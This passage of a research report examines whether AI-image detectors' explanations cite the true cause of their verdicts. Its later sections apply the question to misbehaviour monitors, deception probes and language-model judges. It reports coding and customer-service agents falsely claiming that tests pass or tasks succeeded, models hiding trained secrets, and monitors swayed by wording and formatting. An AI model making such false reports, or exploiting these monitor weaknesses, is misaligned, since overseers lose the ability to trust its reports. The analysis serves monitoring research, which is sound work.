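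The extra examples came from PICA-100K. Pu and colleagues made them by generating pictures, animating them with a video generator, and using the first and last frames as "before" and "after". A model trained on these examples can learn physics only as well as the video generator reproduces it.

PICABench's usual judges may also have limits. GPT-5 scored 52.7% on ShadowBench when judging whether a single shadow was consistent. It should do better on PICABench questions about only whether a shadow is still there, so the marked areas and narrow questions are a sensible design. Judging whether a new shadow matches the room's light would be much harder for it.

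In June 2026, Küchler and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 a real photograph of a room with a lamp on, next to a version in which an editing model had switched the lamp on, and asked which lighting was more realistic. In some cases, including one with pictures by FLUX.2 Max, the model acting as judge preferred the generated picture more often than the real one. The researchers also note that PICABench ranks GPT Image 1.5 first in most categories, although that model had the largest error when they measured the light itself. The two benchmarks use different edits, so this doesn't prove that PICABench's judge was wrong, but it is a reason to check such judges against measurements.

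### Models released since

Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 appear to have no published ShadowBench scores, but there is reason to think they would do better. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading models on 55 benchmarks in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 89.6 on reasoning about three-dimensional scenes and multiple views, close to the human score of 94.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on ShadowBench, scored 66.8, the lowest of the six.

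However, none of the 34 abilities in that comparison is judging shadows or lighting, and progress was uneven. GPT-6 Astra's depth-estimation error was still about 40% higher than a specialized model's (0.63 against 0.44). Rasheed and colleagues find that general-purpose models have progressed most in interpreting what a picture shows, and lag on tasks that require precise geometry. Judging shadows involves both. A rough sense of direction is enough to notice a shadow on the wrong side of an object, but noticing one that is 15 degrees off requires measurement.

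*CueClash* (Dan, November 2026), a benchmark of rendered objects on a plane, suggests that recent models still rely on how a scene looks in the flat picture when that conflicts with its actual layout. One question type asks whether a cube would fit through the gap between two others. A nearby cube can look wider than a distant gap that it would easily fit through. In half of the questions, comparing widths in the picture gives the wrong answer. On that half, in scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 answered 33% correctly with little reasoning and 57% with extended reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 68% correctly with little reasoning, compared with 100% when the widths in the picture were a reliable guide. When the prompt gave the objects' true positions and an exact definition of each relation, the models answered 99% to 100% correctly, so their difficulty was in recovering the layout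 from the picture rather than in reasoning about it.

The weakness could matter for shadows, although this is not a shadow test. Parallel shadows on flat ground converge toward a vanishing point in the picture, so a model that only compared their angles would call some correct shadows inconsistent. The gain from extended reasoning also means that ShadowBench's null result for step-by-step prompts on open models may not hold for newer models.

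### From ability to reliance

If a detector is as skilled as GPT-5 was in June 2026, it may be right that a picture is AI-generated, but it can't reliably have based that verdict on shadow direction, even if it says a shadow falls the wrong way. A model with that skill can barely tell right shadows from wrong ones when asked about nothing else. ShadowBench also highlights the object in question, which a detector asked "real or AI-generated?" would have to find without help.

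This argument has one gap, because a model may contain information that doesn't reach its answers. Dan trained linear probes on two small open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The probes recovered the objects' positions on the ground about as well as a calculation from exact pixel measurements. Yet when the models drew maps of the scenes, the ratio of depth to width was only 25% and 31% of its true value. A model could likewise contain information about a shadow that affects its verdict on authenticity, even if it answers questions about the shadow poorly. That would be surprising, but ruling it out would require changing the shadow and measuring the verdict again. Either way, the model's sentence about the shadow would remain untrustworthy, because the model produces it in the same way as the answers that failed the test.

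Accurate verdicts don't show that a model can recognize physical errors either. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 models in June and July 2026. By June, the best were as good as people in their twenties and thirties at recognizing generated faces. But the visual cues the models cited agreed with their verdicts rather than with whether the portrait was real.

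A future model might score 95% on ShadowBench's pairs and still ignore shadows when it judges authenticity. Asking whether a shadow is consistent directs the model to the shadow, but if it is asked whether a picture is AI-generated, it can use whatever cue is easiest, such as a generation trace. Similarly, volunteers in the experiment by Ostrovsky and colleagues often found inconsistent lighting when they knew to look for it, but not when they were told only to pick the doctored picture.

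## Are the reasons a detector gives the reasons for its verdict?

Detectors that explain their verdicts learn to do so from written examples. Vision-language models write most of these examples, usually after being told whether the image is real or generated. The detector's explanations may describe an image accurately, but nothing in this kind of training requires them to reflect what caused the verdict.

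### How a detector learns to cite shadows

For AIGI-Holmes, Zhou and colleagues had four open models write explanations for 45,000 images from existing collections. When an image was generated, the researchers told the models so and asked for clues that give it away. They listed 13 places to look, including textures, faces, perspective and shadows, and explained that objects under one light should have consistent shadows and that parallel lines should converge at a vanishing point. The models had to begin their answer with "This is a fake image." For a photograph, the researchers gave the same list but asked for signs that the picture is real. The four models then scored one another's explanations, and the researchers kept those with the highest scores.

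An annotating model may be unable to tell a correct shadow from an incorrect one, as newer models also were in ShadowBench. If it is given the image's label, it can still write that the shadows are inconsistent when the label is "fake" and natural when it is "real". Over thousands of examples, the phrase "inconsistent shadows" becomes associated with the label "fake", whatever the shadows look like. A detector trained on these texts learns which reasons people expect for each label.

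For another 20,000 images, the researchers reduced this problem by selecting pictures likely to contain a known defect, such as a malformed hand or a perspective error, and asking the annotating models about that defect. This should make the descriptions more accurate, but it still doesn't connect them to the detector's verdict, because the annotating models wrote them without access to the detector.

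Zhou and colleagues also swapped the instructions on purpose, so that the annotating models argued that photographs were fake and generated images were real. The last training stage used these texts as bad examples. For an image and question x, a preferred text y₊ and a rejected text y₋, it minimizes

−ln σ( β [ ln(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − ln(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)) ] ),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a text, π₀ is the probability before this stage, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. It contains no term for what in the image affected the verdict.

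AIGI-Holmes outputs the label before the reasons. Because a language model produces text from left to right, the written reasons can't have led to the label. At best, they describe evidence that the network had already used.

Training on a fixed format can also make a detector's explanations insensitive to the question. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Before Reasoning*, show that FakeVLM, another detector that explains its verdicts, gave nearly identical answers to different questions. It wrote about forgery even when asked only to describe a picture. They blame training data that pairs one simple question with long, elaborate answers, which teaches a model to attach verbal templates to superficial cues. Their examples don't show how common the problem is.

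Their own detector, Forensic-Chat, learns from varied dialogues instead, but it acquires its two skills from different evidence. First, its image encoder learns to recognize traces by telling photographs from copies that an autoencoder has encoded and decoded. Then its language model learns to compare what a picture shows with commonsense rules. The second stage might make the verdict depend on content as well as traces, but a reader who receives a verdict with a commonsense explanation can't tell which skill produced the verdict.

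Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) deliberately separate the verdict from the explanation in FOX, the detector they present in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*. They train a DINOv3 detector and freeze it before training the model that writes the explanations. That model receives the image, a set of vectors derived from the detector's features, and the detector's verdict as a word in its instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the vectors don't reconstruct the classifier's internal reasoning.

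The vectors carry some information about the particular image. The explanations scored 72.1 for similarity in meaning to reference explanations with the image's own vectors, and 68.9 with vectors from a different image. But a writing model that received only the image and the verdict scored 69.1, so most of the resemblance to the reference explanations doesn't require information from inside the detector.

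### Three measures of explanation quality

People who call an explanation good may mean that a human or model judge agrees with it, that the flaw it cites is present in the image, or that the flaw influenced the verdict. In the bottle example that opens this report, the complaint about the shadow would do well on the first two measures but badly on the third, because correcting the shadow didn't change the verdict.

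If a detector relies on low-frequency traces and its explanation says so, the explanation is faithful, but a judge looking at the picture couldn't see the traces. Training a detector to please such judges could therefore make its explanations less faithful.

Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, measure agreement. Six annotators marked visible flaws in 1,500 fake images, knowing that each image was fake and, for edited photographs, what the edit was. A language model turned their notes into high-quality explanations, and another step produced versions at four lower levels of quality. The researchers used all of these explanations to train a vision-language model called DeepfakeJudge, which receives an image, its true label and an explanation, and rates the explanation from 1 to 5. Another version picks the better of two explanations.

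DeepfakeJudge reached 96.2% accuracy on its own test set and agreed with people on 98.9% of pairs of explanations. The 98.9% comes from an easy sample, because the researchers started with 100 pairs and kept only the roughly 90 on which two annotators agreed. That score would mean about one disagreement in the whole sample. The judge may also be responding partly to detailed, well-organized prose, since the researchers had a model degrade the worse explanations.

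In one of the paper's examples, the judge gives 4 out of 5 to an explanation that cites a large shadow and distorted tires. The judge has no access to the detector that wrote the explanation, so its rating can't reflect whether the shadow affected the verdict.

In *XPlainVerse*, Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) compare a detector's explanation with a well-informed reference. Their dataset contains 470,000 photographs and 530,000 manipulated images. A model wrote the detailed reference explanations for manipulated images. For each one, it received the manipulated image, the original photograph, the editing instruction and a list of the visible differences, so it had a good chance of naming a real change.

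The paper's EvidenceScore uses a small language model to extract the visual clues from both texts and check what share of each text's clues the other supports. The score is the harmonic mean of the two shares. If a detector cites four clues and the reference supports two of them, the first share is 0.5. If the reference has five clues and the detector's text supports two, the second share is 0.4, and the score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. The language model doesn't see the image, so the score measures only indirectly, through the reference, whether the clues are present in the image.

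The results show that the quality of a detector's explanation can differ greatly from the quality of its verdict. F1, given here in percent, measures how well the model detects fakes.

| Model | Generators | F1 | EvidenceScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, fine-tuned on XPlainVerse | familiar | 94.1 | 0.371 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, fine-tuned on XPlainVerse | unfamiliar | 33.4 | 0.221 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, not fine-tuned | familiar | 75.3 | 0.170 |
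| Gemini 3 Flash, not fine-tuned | unfamiliar | 71.8 | 0.135 |

Even human explanations can score low on this measure. When the researchers compared five people's descriptions of the same ten images with one another, the descriptions scored only 0.44. The fine-tuned model was much worse than Gemini at detecting fakes from unfamiliar generators, but its explanations were closer to the references because fine-tuning had taught it to write like them.

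Narang and colleagues attribute the collapse in detection to the model's reliance on traces specific to the training generators. The model learned to write explanations from reference examples that describe visible flaws, such as inconsistent lighting, bad geometry and implausible boundaries. If Narang and colleagues are right, many of the model's correct verdicts depended on generator traces even though its explanations described visible flaws. This is an inference from the pattern of errors, because the researchers did not alter a cited flaw and rerun the detector.

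Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *TriDF*, measure presence more directly. They made about 5,000 pairs of real and fake images, videos and audio clips of people, and had annotators mark the artifacts in the fakes. These range from local blur to impossible anatomy. The detector describes the artifacts it finds in its own words, and a language model matches its answer to the annotators' list of artifact types. If R is the set of artifacts in the detector's answer and A is the set that annotators marked, the main scores are

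Cover = |R ∩ A| / |A| and CHAIR = 1 − |R ∩ A| / |R|.

Suppose the annotators marked four artifacts and the detector cites five, two of which match. Cover is then 0.5 and CHAIR is 0.6. CHAIR is often called the hallucination rate, although an artifact that nobody marked may still be there. People often fail to notice wrong shadows, so such a benchmark could count a correctly reported wrong shadow as a hallucination.

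Jiang-Lin and colleagues found that models that identified artifacts well also tended to classify well, and concluded that perceiving the right evidence is essential to correct decisions. However, they compared different models, and a better image encoder could improve both skills even if the verdicts don't depend on the artifacts.

*Beyond Generation* draws a similar causal conclusion from less evidence. One researcher read the reasons that six models gave for their verdicts on ten face images, with five runs per image. The researcher found no invented flaws, and from this the paper concludes that the models do genuine forensic reasoning. But every wrong verdict also came with coherent reasons, and GPT-4o was wrong in 20 of 48 cases. If the reasons sound equally sensible for right and wrong verdicts, their plausibility is poor evidence of how the model reached its verdict.

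### How EviDet connects the text to the verdict

EviDet, the detector built by Zhang and colleagues, goes further than these benchmarks because its training includes interventions on the evidence. It sorts images into real, fully synthetic and tampered. The process has five steps:

1. The software shrinks the image to 60%, 75% and 90% of its size, restores it each time, and measures how much the fine detail has changed.
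2. A network combines this measurement with DINOv3's features and gives each cell, or patch, of a 32-by-32 grid an evidence score eᵢ between 0 and 1. Together these scores form the evidence map.
3. The classifier receives a weighted average of the patches' features fᵢ, Σ(1 + eᵢ)fᵢ / Σ(1 + eᵢ), and chooses a label.
4. During training, the software suppresses some of the patches and checks how the verdict changes.
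5. The researchers freeze the detector and train a language model to write an explanation from its features, its predicted label and the evidence map.

A patch with the highest evidence score counts only twice as much in the average as a patch with the lowest, so a map could look convincing while hardly affecting the verdict. The interventions in the fourth step are meant to prevent this. For each patch, the software computes

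Mᵢ = σ((eᵢ − ē)/τ),

where ē is the average evidence score and a smaller τ makes the division between patches sharper. The "keep" intervention multiplies each patch's features by Mᵢ, which mostly preserves the highlighted patches. The "drop" intervention multiplies them by 1 − Mᵢ, which mostly removes those patches. Apart from constant weights, the added training loss is

−ln P_keep + max(0, m − (P_original − P_drop)),

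where each P is the probability of "fake" under that condition. The first term rewards a map whose highlighted patches are enough to support the verdict. The second penalizes the detector unless removing those patches lowers the probability by at least m, which the researchers set between 0.10 and 0.15.

The language model in the last step might still ignore the map and write stock phrases. To discourage this, EviDet uses contrastive decoding, which computes the probability of each possible next word twice, once with the map and once with the map set to zero. It then ranks the likeliest words by

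ln p_map + α(ln p_map − ln p_zero),

with α = 1. As an invented example, suppose "lighting" has a probability of 0.30 with or without the map, while "boundary" has a probability of 0.20 with the map and 0.05 without it. Ordinary decoding favors "lighting". Contrastive decoding gives it a score of −1.20 and "boundary" a score of −0.22, so "boundary" wins.

Zhang and colleagues tested the explanations on TriDF's images. The last column gives the share of explanations that cite at least one artifact annotators had not marked.

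| System | Cover | CHAIR | Any unmarked artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 0.006 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, not fine-tuned | 0.256 | 0.807 | 0.999 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, not fine-tuned | 0.228 | 0.654 | 0.874 |
| EviDet without keep and drop training | 0.210 | 0.743 | 0.964 |
| EviDet without contrastive decoding | 0.247 | 0.726 | 0.933 |
| EviDet | 0.385 | 0.540 | 0.840 |

Contrastive decoding lowered EviDet's hallucination rate from 0.73 to 0.54. EviDet also found more of the marked artifacts, so the rate didn't fall because it said less. The fourth row includes contrastive decoding, so the method seems to help much more when the map comes from a detector trained with interventions. Still, more than half of the artifacts the full system cites don't match the annotations. These scores also measure whether artifacts are present, so the lower hallucination rate doesn't show that the cited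 artifacts influenced the verdict.

### What the deletion tests establish

The deletion tests come closer to measuring influence. Zhang and colleagues ranked the patches in several ways, then measured how much the detector's probability of "fake" fell on average when they kept only the top patches and when they removed those patches. With a good map, the probability should fall only a little in the first case and a lot in the second.

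| Ranking of patches | Fall when keeping only the top patches | Fall when removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.263 | 0.176 |
| DINOv3's attention | 0.074 | 0.505 |
| Change in fine detail after resizing | 0.117 | 0.508 |
| EviDet's evidence map | 0.065 | 0.788 |

The large fall after removing the highlighted patches clearly shows that their features matter to this detector. Keeping only those patches doesn't show this, because keeping a random selection preserved the verdict just as well. In a separate check of individual images, about 94% of "fully synthetic" verdicts and 93% of "tampered" verdicts passed both tests.

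But EviDet's training had rewarded this behavior, so the researchers also tested a detector trained without the interventions. Removing the 20% of patches that the map ranked highest lowered this detector's probability of "fake" by 0.404, while removing a random 20% made almost no difference. The map therefore identified influential patches even without that training.

Oddly, keeping only the top 20% of patches in the same test lowered the probability by 0.553, but keeping a random 20% did not lower it. This may be because a random fifth of the patches has nearly the same average features as the whole picture, while the top fifth has an average unlike any the classifier was trained on. If so, part of the drop after removing highlighted patches may also come from the unusual average of the patches that remain.

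Deleting a patch removes its light, texture and traces together, so deletion, like a heat map, can't show which of them mattered. If EviDet highlights a face and its text mentions "inconsistent lighting", the test supports the claim that the features at the face mattered, but not that the lighting did.

The way the map is made gives reason to doubt the explanations. The map starts from a measurement of fine detail, and for fully synthetic images the training favors patches where that measurement is high. The language model learned to write from about 3,000 reference explanations, so it could be translating a map of fine-detail anomalies into familiar remarks about light.

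Two of the paper's failure cases show explanations that do not match the evidence. In one, someone had edited a stop sign, and the map was brightest on the sign, but the explanation also described the shadows under two pedestrians outside the edited area as looking inconsistent. In the other, EviDet mistook a generated picture of a tent for a photograph, and its explanation supported that verdict with the comment that the long shadows fitted the low sun.

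### Correcting the flaw that the explanation cites

To test whether a shadow cited by a detector influenced its verdict, an experimenter has to correct the shadow, keep the generation traces and run the detector again. The reverse test removes the traces and leaves the shadow wrong. The crossed test already provides the versions needed for both. For these tests, though, the experimenter should add the traces by regenerating the photograph with a diffusion model at low strength, because some frozen-feature detectors hardly respond to an autoencoder round trip.

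The test starts with the version that has both a moved shadow and traces, and continues only if the detector labels it AI-generated and cites that shadow. The experimenter records the detector's text as well as its score for every version. Comparing the score of the starting image with those of the corrected version (right shadow, traces) and the trace-free version (wrong shadow, no traces) gives four possible patterns:

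| Correcting the shadow | Removing the traces | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | No change | The verdict depended on the shadow, as the text says. |
| No change | Score falls | The verdict depended on the traces, and the text cites the wrong reason. |
| Score falls | Score falls | Both mattered, so the text is true but incomplete. |
| No change | No change | Either one was enough, or neither mattered. |

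The last pattern is easy to misread. A detector might label an image AI-generated if it finds either a wrong shadow or a generation trace. When both are present, correcting only the shadow or removing only the trace doesn't change the verdict, because the other is still enough to trigger it. The shadow was still a true reason for the verdict. If the score falls only when the shadow is corrected and the trace is removed together, the evidence was redundant. If the score stays high even then, the detector must be responding to something else.

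The second pattern can also include a milder form of redundancy. If the trace-free version still scores well above the version with neither the trace nor the wrong shadow, the wrong shadow can raise the score by itself, even though it added nothing while the stronger trace was present. The bottle example at the start of the report has the same limitation. Correcting the bottle's shadow showed that the detector could reach its verdict without the wrong shadow, but it didn't rule out that the detector could use it.

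The text can change independently of the verdict. If the complaint about the shadow disappears after the correction but the score stays the same, the text describes the image accurately without explaining the verdict. If the complaint remains, the text wasn't responding to the shadow. If removing the traces changes the label to "real" and the text now describes the shadow as correct when it is still wrong, that would suggest the text follows the label, as it seems to have done for the picture of the tent.

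This last possibility would be simpler to check with FOX, because its writing model receives the verdict as a word. An experimenter could change "fake" to "real" in the instructions, keep the image and the detector's vectors the same, and count how often the description of the shadows reverses. For AIGI-Holmes, the experimenter would also have to record the language model's own score, because the combined score includes two classifiers that produce no text.

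*Beyond Generation* includes an experiment that resembles the reverse test. The experiment regenerated Gemini-made pictures at low strength to disrupt an invisible watermark while changing the visible content as little as possible. Gemini's detection accuracy was 10% lower on the watermarked pictures than on the regenerated ones. The study suggests that the watermark hides visible flaws, but regeneration may also have added traces that Gemini could detect. The study audited explanations only in its first experiment, so it did not compare Gemini's explanations before and after regeneration. That comparison would have shown whether Gemini cited new visual flaws in pictures that looked almost the same.

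Each explanation is about one image, so an average over many images can hide differences between them. A useful result would be the share of explanations citing a faulty shadow for which correcting the shadow lowers the detector's score by more than a control edit of similar size, with separate figures for heavily compressed images, where the traces are weaker.

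## What follows for monitors that judge the behavior of AI systems?

A misbehavior monitor usually works from a record of what an AI agent did. The record may include the agent's messages, its written reasoning, and a log of its commands and their output. Some monitors are language models that read the record and write a verdict, often with a reason. Others are probes trained on the monitored model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) and return only a score.

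A physical cue corresponds to a fact that someone can check without the monitor, such as whether the tests ran or whether a refund reached the database. A report is wrong only if it doesn't match what happened, just as a shadow is wrong only if it doesn't match the light. A generation trace corresponds to any feature that accompanied misconduct in the monitor's training examples without being part of the misconduct, such as wording, format, topic or the style of the model that produced the examples. If one model wrote all the deceptive examples and people wrote the honest ones, a monitor could score well just by recognizing that model's prose.

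Ordinary records also contain such features. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. A monitor could therefore catch all nine false reports without reading the records by flagging every claim of completion, but it would also flag every agent that had really finished.

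### A coding agent that reports passing tests

Suppose a coding agent repairs a date parser and reports, "The tests pass." A monitor raises an alarm and explains that the log shows three failed tests. The log does show them, so the explanation is accurate. To find out whether the failures caused the alarm, an experimenter can prepare four versions of the record:

| | Ordinary wording | Suspicious wording |
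|---|---|---|
| **Report true** | "The tests pass." Log: 41 passed. | "All tests pass successfully!" Log: 41 passed. |
| **Report false** | "The tests pass." Log: 38 passed, 3 failed. | "All tests pass successfully!" Log: 38 passed, 3 failed. |

The experimenter edits the log so that the unchanged report becomes false. This is easier than moving a shadow in an image, because replacing text leaves no visible trace. Changing the report's wording is harder, because the new version must make the same claim. For example, "Everything works perfectly now" would go beyond the evidence even if all 41 tests had passed. Which wording is suspicious depends on the monitor's training examples, and a simple classifier that counts words in those examples can identify the phrases that predict the label.

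The alarm rate, meaning the share of cases in a version that the monitor flags, takes the place of the fake rate. These figures are invented:

| Version | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, ordinary | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| False, ordinary | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| True, suspicious | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| False, suspicious | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Suppose all three monitors justify their alarms by citing failed tests. Using the same calculation as for shadows, Monitor A has a truth effect of 0.11 and a wording effect of 0.71. Even when the log contains failures and A cites them accurately, it would usually have raised the alarm without them. Monitor B has a truth effect of 0.87 and a wording effect of 0.03, which fits its explanations. Monitor C seldom raises an alarm unless the report is both false and emphatic. Its explanations leave out the wording, so a user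 who believed them would not expect it to miss 92% of the plainly worded false reports.

Monitor B needs one more check, because it may react only to the word "failed" in the log. The experimenter can pair the failing log with an honest report, "Three tests still fail." A monitor that compares the report with the log should not flag this version.

A script can sometimes supply the correct label. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares agents' final messages with their command logs to count the runs in which an agent claims that the tests pass without having run any. Other false reports take more judgment to label. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that tested a plugin with a mock client and reported that the plugin should start normally. The test had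 passed, but the plugin hung when the user tried it. Of the 339 false or unsupported claims they classified, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

Yang and colleagues also checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of them. When GPT-6 Astra was given the reports and logs and simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With a procedure that checks each claim against the log, those figures rose to 87% and 91%. This is good evidence that the model can compare a report with a log. But the agents wrote these reports in their own words, so unfaithful claims may have been worded differently from faithful ones, and the scores don't show how much the wording helped the model.

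### What deception probes respond to

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a crossed test on probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had language models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the normal assistant consistently says. In the first test, each answer came after the instructions that produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the character's instructions. In the second, the true and false answers both came after the character's instructions.

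They also built a test in which the true answer disobeys an instruction. The model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B for ranking true answers above false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
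|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same kind of statements, plus questions that the model must answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

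An AUC of 0.032 means the probe almost always ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. This reversal suggests a shortcut, as it did for the CLIP-based detector that scored photographs as more "generated" than GAN images. The probe had probably learned something like obedience, which usually accompanies honesty in a model trained to be honest.

The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising because they designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. The 0.976 is more informative because it comes from role-play that was absent from training. A probe that passes the known tests could still rely on other shortcuts. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but its AUC was 0.171 when both answers followed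 the character's instructions.

Probes for harmful requests, a related kind of monitor, can respond more to phrasing than to harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on activations and then replaced the harmful part of each request, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". One probe on Llama 3.1 8B had classified 99.5% of its original test examples correctly, but it flagged about 79% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to remove phrasing typical of harmful requests, the probe flagged only 4%.

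This comparison lacks the fourth version, a harmful request in ordinary phrasing, so it doesn't show how many such requests the probe would miss. GPT-4o may also have changed more than the phrasing. But a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, nearly as good as the probes, so the data contained a usable shortcut.

A lie detector's performance also depends on how the model came to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested detectors on models they had instructed to lie and on 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The median balanced accuracy of a probe trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained ones. That of a probe based on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes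 still had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so some of the loss came from badly placed thresholds.

The researchers then instructed the model to keep the gender secret instead of training it to. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training had caused its earlier decline. The other probe was near chance even without that training, probably because this kind of lie was too different from the probe's training examples.

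Better designs may help. Older probes usually read one layer of a model, while those in *Telling FIBS* (2026) read six, and the paper reports that they effectively detect sabotage as well as deception that the model doesn't put into words. However, a single probe may not be able to detect every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared probes built from descriptions of 16 kinds of deception and found that their outputs fell into several clusters.

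### What sways language-model judges

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked five language models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks, and used a database to determine the right answer. In some failed runs the agent admitted failure, and in others it falsely claimed success. In pairs with one run of each kind, the judges gave the honest run the higher failure score roughly 70% to 82% of the time. A judge that followed the database would have no reason to rank either kind above the other, since the task had failed in both.

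These runs differ in more than the closing message, so Advani also ran a small matched test. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures to claim success, leaving the agents' actions unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. Confident wording alone can change a verdict, though it usually didn't. It also doesn't account for all of the judges' errors, since removing the closing message raised Sonnet's AUC for telling false successes from real ones only from 0.576 to 0.640.

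Advani recommends using a classifier based on word frequencies to select runs for human review. The classifier relies on wording by design, and its most useful features included "successfully" and "has been". It had an AUC of about 0.83 on new tasks but only 0.67 when moved between airline and retail conversations. Like a trace-based image detector, it can be useful on familiar material even if the features it uses don't explain well what is wrong.

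Formatting influences judges too. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five judges compared identical content in plain prose and in Markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and lists. Four of the five strongly preferred Markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators averaged 57%.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested the choices and explanations of six models that judged pairs of answers or stories. The researchers labeled one text in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. When judging stories, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text 71 percentage points more often when that text had the newer date, and none of its explanations mentioned the dates.

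Mentioning a label doesn't show that it affected the choice. When the labels gave an author's ethnicity, 46% of Qwen3-235B's explanations on factual questions mentioned it, but swapping the labels changed its choices by only 3 points. The study counts mentions across all explanations, including those for choices that the label didn't affect, so the 46% rate doesn't show how often the model disclosed a real influence. A rate of zero is still clear evidence of omission. All six judges are much older than today's leading models, so the percentages may not apply to current monitors.

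*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls a judge cue-invariant if irrelevant changes leave both its decisions and explanations the same on average. Training a monitor to cite evidence doesn't guarantee cue invariance. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) selected 6,000 monitor reports with correct verdicts to help build a monitor that gives evidence. As with AIGI-Holmes, a report can pass this selection even if its stated reasons didn't cause the verdict.

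### Does written reasoning name the cue that changed the answer?

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor may read an agent's chain of thought as evidence, and a monitor that is itself a reasoning model may offer its own as an explanation. The usual test of whether such reasoning is faithful uses a matched pair of inputs. As *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes it, the inputs differ only in whether they include a hint, and a changed answer shows that the model relied on the hint.

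In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint, and averaged 53.9% for hints that tested whether the model would go along with someone else's answer.

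A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but final answers are usually shorter and leave out much of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. The exact rates are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

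*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an argument it would otherwise have missed, and the model might then base its answer on that argument. The paper also warns that searching for words can mislead, because reasoning may repeat a hint that had no influence. The matched pair shows that the hint changed the answer, and the text shows whether the model disclosed it, but neither shows that the rest of the reasoning is false.

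### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Deception has no defining rule like the geometry of shadows. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. Applying this definition requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. The paper compares a poker player's bluff with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Changing the situation can help test this, for instance by checking whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly skeptical.

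Similarly, the test log can show that "The tests pass" is false, but not whether the agent meant to mislead, misread the output or repeated a phrase that usually ends such reports. The log is therefore a sound basis for labels for a monitor of false reports, but labels for intent require evidence from several related situations.

Role-play makes deception even harder to label. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther character's false answer as a lie, whereas Smith and colleagues consider it unclear whether playing a deceptive character is strategic deception. If it isn't, a deception probe that doesn't flag role-play may be working correctly.

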